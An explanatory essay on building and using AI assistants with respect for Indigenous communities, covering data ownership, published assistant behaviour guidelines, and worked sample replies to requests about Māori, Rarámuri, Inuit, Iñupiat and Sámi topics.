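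A researcher could test whether it matters who makes the data by training or testing the same model on two datasets of equal size, one written by native speakers and one machine-translated, and having speakers judge the answers. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (Bagheri Nezhad, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, describes a similar project for Danish called DaKultur. The project found translated data inadequate for assessing a model's awareness of Danish culture, while data from native speakers made people more willing to accept the results and made automatic scoring more useful.

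Danes have a state, a large literature and plenty of text online, so this is evidence about a national culture. The difference could be larger for a people who appear less in training data, or harder to detect if the model can barely write their language. None of the Indigenous projects described here made the comparison. The Danish result also concerns native speakers rather than community control, since a company could pay Danes to write questions and keep all the rights.

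Bagheri Nezhad also concludes from the wider literature that the amount of training data remains one of the best predictors of performance. The two findings are compatible because translated text in bulk can give a model grammar and general knowledge, while a much smaller amount from speakers can supply or check what English sources lack. "As much as" is too simple, since the balance depends on the task. Quantity seems to matter more for speech recognition, but one cook may be a better source than a million translated pages for the name of a kitchen tool.

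### Training, context or testing

A community with a good set of recordings or texts can use it in three ways, which differ in how much it has to give away:

| Use | What others receive | Can the community take it back? | Evidence of better output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | All of the data, unless the community trains the model itself | Not from a finished model | Better translation and speech recognition in several languages |
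| Context supplied with a question | The relevant passages, or nothing if the model runs locally | Yes, for later questions | Large gains on 30 recipes, mostly poor answers in Māori |
| Testing | Scores, if the community runs the test itself | Yes, while the test stays private | None directly, but it shows which model to trust |

A community keeps the most control when it tests privately. It can keep the questions and the marking guide to itself and publish only the results, as Te Hiku does with its speech benchmark. Testing a commercial assistant does require sending the questions to the company's computers, but not the correct answers. A public test lacks this protection. Joshi and colleagues put their recipes online for researchers, under Karya's own licence, and any developer who ignored the terms could train on them.

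The firmest evidence of better output comes from training. Translation programs for four Indian tribal languages and for Nheengatu improved after training on new sentence pairs. These gains came from having suitable data in each language, and neither project tested whether community control over the data made a difference.

Context is a sensible compromise, especially for a school or an archive. The community can correct a passage and have the assistant use the new version the next day, and it can remove a story from the library altogether. But the model has to read the language well enough to use what it finds, and the Māori tests show that this can't be assumed. Only people who use that particular system benefit, so a tourist asking ChatGPT about Ho cooking would not.

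### Whose work, and whose community

About 100 recipes per language may be enough to test a model, as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge, but probably not to improve one. Collecting more would mean more work for the same people. Each recipe needed a minimum of roughly five to seven steps, with photographs and captions, and some dishes had to wait until their greens or fruit were in season. The flat rate felt unfair to women whose dishes took more effort, but paying less for simple food would have implied that it was less authentic. As a compromise, Karya required a minimum number of steps. It still deserves credit for paying per recipe and disclosing the rate.

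The choice of contributors also shapes the result. Karya looked for women aged 15 to 45 who could read and write their language and had access to a smartphone. It had good reasons for choosing women, who had few other chances to earn money and knew a lot about cooking. But the age limit excluded most grandmothers, who probably taught many of these dishes, and the literacy rule excluded people who know the language only by ear, although they could have used the app. Some communities hesitated at first to share traditional knowledge. The dataset doesn't include those who stayed away, so a model's score on it doesn't show what they would have wanted an assistant to know.

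Joshi and colleagues call their collection "community-generated", and the words, pictures and voices came from the villages. But the project's staff chose the subject and languages and set the rules. Contributors gave informed consent but, as far as the paper describes, had no say over who uses the recipes next. This is well-run crowdsourcing, whereas the Inuit project is closer to being community-led because the partners defined the terms and made credit for their language a priority, though the researchers picked the documents. A developer who wants to describe data as community-made could be asked who chose the subject and who can refuse the next use. Azin and colleagues mention one group that acted as though it could refuse. The Algonquian Dictionaries Project, which forbids unauthorised data mining, found that someone had taken its material for AI and demanded that the repositories delete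 it.

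## What an assistant should do with particular requests

A people that keeps its recordings private may still have no say in what ChatGPT tells a tourist who asks for one of that people's legends. The company that makes the assistant decides that, and the largest companies have published documents describing how they want their assistants to behave.

### What the laboratories ask for

The most detailed of these is OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a long list of rules with good and bad sample answers. When an assistant presents "less mainstream" traditions, OpenAI wants it to give cultural context and represent the group with respect. One sample question is about the jirga, a council of elders in parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan. The good answer explains why people value jirgas and adds that some rulings have drawn criticism on human rights grounds. The bad answer is that modern courts should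 probably replace them.

Several other rules deal with stereotypes. In one example, a user in traditional dress asks over video for dinner recipes. The assistant should ask which cuisines the user likes, and OpenAI calls it "presumptuous and potentially offensive" to choose recipes to match the outfit. In another, a user wants an explanation of cloud computing in a Mexican accent. The assistant should use the accent without changing the content of the explanation. OpenAI counts both a refusal and an answer about a tortilla factory in the cloud as mistakes.

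On uncertainty, OpenAI ranks a confident right answer as best, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in August 2026 the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how assistants should handle questions with false or unsupported premises.

Anthropic relies more on the model's judgement. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it asks Claude to be wary of flattening the world's diversity, help people on their own terms and be open about its uncertainty. Google's published policy guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and mainly list harmful output to avoid.

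None of this settles who judges whether a portrayal is respectful. OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Its own fixed rules come first, then system-level instructions, then those of developers and users, and finally guidelines, which are defaults that the others can override. The people portrayed have no place in that order unless they are the developer or the user. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, call such people indirect stakeholders, giving the example of a patient whose doctor uses a model to write clinical notes. They offer no formula for deciding whose interests come first, but suggest asking who has little voice in the design and who is most likely to be harmed. Indigenous peoples are often in both groups.

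OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the aim as AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Supporters of wider coverage would stress "access", while supporters of community control would stress "help shape". A model may not follow published rules, so *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a set of tests for how well models follow them.

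### Six requests

The three views lead to different answers to the same request. Nobody has asked their supporters about these six, so the table extends the reasoning behind each view:

| Request | Wider coverage | Community control | Restraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retell a Māori creation story | Tell it in full, with its variants | Tell a version that Māori have chosen to publish | Give an outline and point to a Māori telling |
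| Write a tattoo in Rarámuri | Give a best attempt with a warning | Send the user to speakers who can approve the wording | Write nothing in Rarámuri |
| Play an Inuit elder | Play a well-informed character | Play one only if Inuit helped to create it | Write about an elder instead of speaking as one |
| Say what Indigenous people think about mining | Describe many positions | Report what bodies with a mandate have said | Ask which people and which mine |
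| Put medicine instructions into Rarámuri | Translate, then have a speaker check | Use wording that speakers have already approved | Leave it to an interpreter |
| Plan a budget for a user who mentions being Sámi | Know local prices and any grants for Sámi people | Let the user decide whether being Sámi matters | Don't bring up Sámi life |

### A creation story and a tattoo

Supporters of all three views would rule out invented episodes in the creation story. OpenAI lets assistants write things that aren't true where a reasonable user wouldn't expect the truth, as in fiction. That exception doesn't apply here, even though a retelling looks like fiction, because someone who asks for a Māori creation story expects one that Māori tell. The assistant can choose its own wording, but it shouldn't add gods or events.

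The remaining disagreement is about length. Māori have written down and published their accounts since the nineteenth century, so an assistant has good material and little reason to be brief. It might reply:

> This follows an account that Te Rangikāheke, of the Ngāti Rangiwewehi tribe, wrote around 1850. Ranginui, the sky, and Papatūānuku, the earth, held each other so tightly that their children lived in the dark between them. The children argued about what to do. Tūmatauenga wanted to kill their parents. Tāne wanted to push them apart, and only Tāwhirimātea, who became the god of winds, objected. Tāne lay on his back, put his feet against the sky and pushed until the light came in. Tāwhirimātea attacked his brothers with storms in revenge. Other tribes tell it differently. In one South Island account, Papatūānuku was first the wife of Takaroa, god of the sea.

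Naming a writer and a tribe takes no more room than writing "an ancient legend tells us", and it lets the reader look them up. If the assistant knows a people's stories only from one missionary's book, it should give a shorter answer and mention the missionary.

The tattoo is harder. Suppose a user wants "My grandmother walks with me" in Rarámuri, the grandmother's language. When Vasselli and colleagues tested models on Rarámuri, none understood enough to rule out luck, and nobody has shown that newer ones write it well. OpenAI's ranking puts no answer above a hedged wrong one, so the choice depends on how likely the phrase is to be right. Let *p* be that probability, *b* the benefit of a right phrase compared with none, and *c* the cost of a wrong one. Writing the phrase makes sense only if *pb* is greater than (1 − *p*)*c*, which means:

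*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong tattoo is 19 times as bad as a right one is good, the assistant should be at least 95 percent sure. If the user only wants to try a greeting on a friend who speaks Rarámuri and would enjoy correcting it, *b* and *c* are about equal, and anything better than even odds will do. OpenAI ranks the outcomes but doesn't say how far apart they are, so the assistant has to judge *b* and *c* from the request. It also has no reliable *p* for a language in which nobody has tested its writing. Supporters of wider coverage would add a warning to the phrase, but the warning won't be on the user's arm. Restraint has the better case here, provided the assistant still helps:

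> I can't write Rarámuri well enough for something permanent. The language also varies from place to place, so the best person to ask is a speaker from your grandmother's area. Here's a message in Spanish that you could send to a teacher or translator there: "Busco a alguien que hable rarámuri para traducir una frase corta para un tatuaje: 'Mi abuela camina conmigo'. ¿Podría ayudarme? ¿Cuánto cobra?" I'd also ask a second speaker to read the result before you book the appointment.

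### Playing an elder

The creator of the Bush Legend videos invented an Aboriginal presenter, and anyone can ask an assistant for a similar character in one line. Claire and colleagues begin their study of AI companions with Liv, a profile that Meta introduced in 2023. Liv was a "proud Black queer momma of two" who loved Juneteenth, Kwanzaa and her mother's fried chicken. After people called her a caricature in 2025, Meta shut down its AI profiles.

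Their audit suggests why a label alone produces a stereotype. They had three models answer an aggression questionnaire, scored from 29 to 145, as people of different races. The models' average scores for an Indigenous person were within 5 points of each other, while those for a white person were up to 21 points apart, mostly because of one model. Still, the three models' portrayals of an Indigenous person were more alike than their portrayals of a white person, and all three gave the Indigenous person the highest average score.

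The researchers also interviewed 12 people in the United States who use AI companions. Each participant chose a race and gender for a chatbot and talked to two versions without knowing how they differed. The first version had instructions to act out its race and bring it up naturally, and the second had instructions to have no race. The vast majority preferred the second version, and one participant preferred the first. Some thought the second version played their chosen race better, although its instructions were to have no race. One participant called the first version's references to race "forced" but also disliked the complete lack of culture in the second, and wanted something subtler.

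None of the 12 participants was Indigenous. Claire and colleagues stress that a user's satisfaction doesn't show that the people portrayed would accept the portrayal. Some participants hoped to get the perspective of another race from such a chatbot. The researchers therefore advise companies to make clear that a generated character doesn't represent a community and that its stories about its upbringing are fiction. This matters even more when the character is called an elder, because the word implies that a community respects the speaker's knowledge.

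Supporters of all three views could agree that an assistant shouldn't imitate a real elder or make up sacred teachings. Suppose a user asks it to play an Inuit elder and advise on whether to take a job in another city:

> This is the opinion of one man I made up, not Inuit teaching. Joanasie is 71 and drove a water truck in Iqaluit for thirty years. "You want me to say something about the land," he says. "I want to know who you'd be leaving behind. My daughter took a job in Ottawa. It was a good job. I was angry for a year, and then I got used to the phone." Who would you be leaving, and how often could you get back?

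Joanasie has a job, a temper and a daughter, unlike the silent, smiling elder in the 2023 story. Supporters of community control could still object that no Inuit person helped create him. If a museum in Nunavut built a character from interviews with elders who had agreed to this use, that character could speak about much more than Joanasie does.

### What Indigenous people think about mining

This question assumes that there is one Indigenous opinion. An assistant should correct that, but "opinions vary" isn't an answer either.

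OpenAI asks assistants to give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and the evidence for it. With a small people, the result depends on whose acceptance counts. Few Swedes depend on any particular valley for their reindeer, so herders' objections to a mine there would get little space if the assistant counted all Swedes. They would get most of the space if it counted only the people who use the valley. The assistant has to decide whom the question is about before it can apply the rule. Here that is Indigenous people, and nobody has polled all 476 million of them. It could reply:

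> Indigenous views on mining differ, often within the same area. In north-west Alaska, NANA, a corporation whose shareholders are Iñupiat, owns the land under the Red Dog zinc mine and earns money from the mine. People in Kivalina, an Iñupiat village downstream, have sued the mine's operator over water pollution. In Sweden, the Sámi Parliament has opposed a planned iron mine at Gállok, partly because of how it would affect reindeer herding. For many communities, much of the argument is about whether anyone asked for their consent. Is there a particular mine or people you want to know about?

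It is better to give the examples before asking the question, because a user who doesn't yet know any mine by name can still learn from them. Supporters of restraint would ask the question first. The examples also show why it isn't enough to find an official body and repeat its position. The corporation and the village both have some claim to speak for Iñupiat people, so a reply that cited only one of them would be accurate but misleading.

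### Medicine instructions

A health worker in northern Mexico might ask for a Rarámuri version of "one tablet in the morning and one at night, with food, for seven days". Not translating this could do more harm than not translating the tattoo into the same language, because the patient will go home with the tablets either way. A mistranslation could also do far more harm, because the patient might take the wrong dose. OpenAI's usual advice on medical questions is to inform the user and recommend a professional, which doesn't help much here because the user is a professional who needs an interpreter.

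Supporters of all three views should agree that nobody ought to rely on an unchecked translation of a dose. Having the assistant translate its Rarámuri back into Spanish wouldn't be a safe check, since a model can sometimes recover good Spanish from a bad translation. A useful reply gets the instructions across in another way:

> I can't be sure a Rarámuri translation from me would be right, so please don't rely on one for a dose. I suggest asking for an interpreter, by phone if there's nobody at the clinic. In the meantime, you could draw one row for each of the seven days, showing a sun with one tablet and a moon with one tablet, each beside a plate of food. Then you could ask the patient to show you, with the tablets, what to take tonight and tomorrow morning. On the label, you could write "1 pastilla en la mañana y 1 en la noche, con comida, durante 7 días."

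Pictures can also mislead, so the patient should demonstrate the dose. In the long term, it would be better for Rarámuri speakers and doctors to approve a few dozen standard instructions for the assistant to copy instead of composing its own. This would give patients more in their language, leave the wording to speakers and keep the assistant from improvising, so it should satisfy supporters of all three views.

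### A budget, and a user who happens to be Sámi

A nurse in Tromsø mentions being Sámi, takes home 34,000 kroner a month, pays 13,000 in rent and wants to save 60,000 in a year. An assistant trained to be culturally aware might open with "bures" and set aside money for reindeer, which would be tokenism because neither has anything to do with the request.

Models can rely on stereotypes even when users say less about themselves. *Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek et al., 2025) tested models on artificial conversations containing stereotypical hints about the user, and examined both their answers and their internal representations. The models inferred the user's demographic group from the hints, and for several groups the inference persisted even after the user claimed a different identity. Adjusting the internal representations towards the identity the user had given largely corrected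 this. That adjustment would stop a model from misidentifying the nurse, but it would not stop the model from giving too much weight to the word "Sámi", much as explicit profiles pulled predictions towards the typical member of a group.

Claire and colleagues describe two ideas of fairness that apply here. Under invariance, a system treats every group identically, and under adaptation, it varies its behaviour to suit the group. For a budget, invariance is the right starting point. OpenAI gives a similar example, in which Mike and Maria hand in the same proof and should get the same mark. The companion study adds some indirect support. When the researchers first tried ordinary scenes such as meeting at a party, race made so little difference to the conversation that they switched to pointed questions about violence and obedience. If race hardly matters to small talk at a party, being Sámi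 is unlikely to matter to an electricity bill. The assistant could reply:

> To save 60,000 kroner in a year, you need to put aside 5,000 a month. After rent, that leaves 16,000. You could start with 5,000 for food, 1,500 for transport and 2,500 for electricity, phone and insurance, which leaves 7,000 for everything else. You could also set up the transfer for payday so that you don't have to decide every month. Do you have any large costs or income that come only once or twice a year?

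One way to check the reply for tokenism is to replace "Sámi" with "left-handed" in the request. The reply should stay the same, and it does. Its last question is useful to any user, and it lets them bring up their culture without the assistant guessing about it. A Sámi nurse who owns part of a family herd could mention income from the autumn slaughter, while another might mention car repairs.

### Where the working rules fail

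The six replies follow five rules: name the people and the source, show disagreement within the group, treat its members as contemporaries, mark uncertain language, and leave culture out where it is irrelevant. Each rule leads to bad answers for some requests.

Naming a source can make things worse when a people restricts a story, because the reference leads the user to the text. If a user asks in July for one of the Navajo Coyote stories, which are meant for winter, the assistant could explain the custom, describe who Coyote is and leave the story itself for winter. This would frustrate a Navajo teacher preparing December lessons, and the assistant can't check who is asking. For a seasonal story, it seems reasonable to believe the teacher. For a song that only initiated men may hear, it is safer to decline whoever asks, because the words can't be taken back. OpenAI tells assistants to assume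 that users have the right to share any text they paste in. That makes sense for copyright, but a user may own a book containing a song they aren't allowed to hear.

Showing disagreement is misleading when there isn't much. If a user asks whether schools should have beaten children for speaking Sámi or Māori, an assistant that looks for a second side is inventing one. OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. In a village of 200 people, the disagreement may be real, but reporting it can expose the people involved. If an assistant says that "one family supports the mine", that may be true, but the neighbours will know exactly whom to blame.

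Treating people as contemporaries doesn't mean moving everyone into the present, since characters in a novel set in 1890 shouldn't have mobile phones. The rule can also lead an assistant to favor engineers over herders. A young Sámi woman who herds reindeer for a living is as modern as Elle, and a story about her doesn't need to include a laptop to show that.

The rule to mark uncertain language is the easiest for a user to switch off. OpenAI classes its advice on expressing uncertainty as a guideline, the lowest level of authority, so a user who asks for no caveats should normally get none. But removing caveats doesn't make the assistant any better at Rarámuri. A wrong phrase without a caveat is a confident error, which OpenAI ranks as the worst kind of answer. This raises *c*, so the assistant needs to be surer before it offers a phrase. It should still decline the tattoo request, in one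 sentence and without a lecture.

Software can leave even less room for comment. Suppose a shop prints mugs automatically and tells the assistant to return only the translation. OpenAI wants the assistant to comply without comment in such cases, and any comment would be printed on the mug anyway. The shop's developer has to solve this in advance by giving the assistant a way to return "no translation available" and by limiting the shop to languages that speakers have checked.

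Leaving culture out is a mistake when the assistant wrongly assumes that it is irrelevant. Claire and colleagues warn that a system that treats everyone identically tends to default to the majority's habits. A standard budget may assume a monthly salary and a household of one or two, which suits the nurse in Tromsø but not a herder who gets most of the year's income in a few weeks. Culture can matter even when a request looks purely financial. Norway's Sámi Parliament offers grants to some students who take Sámi. If the nurse were a student short of money, an assistant that left out these grants to avoid tokenism would deprive the user of useful information.
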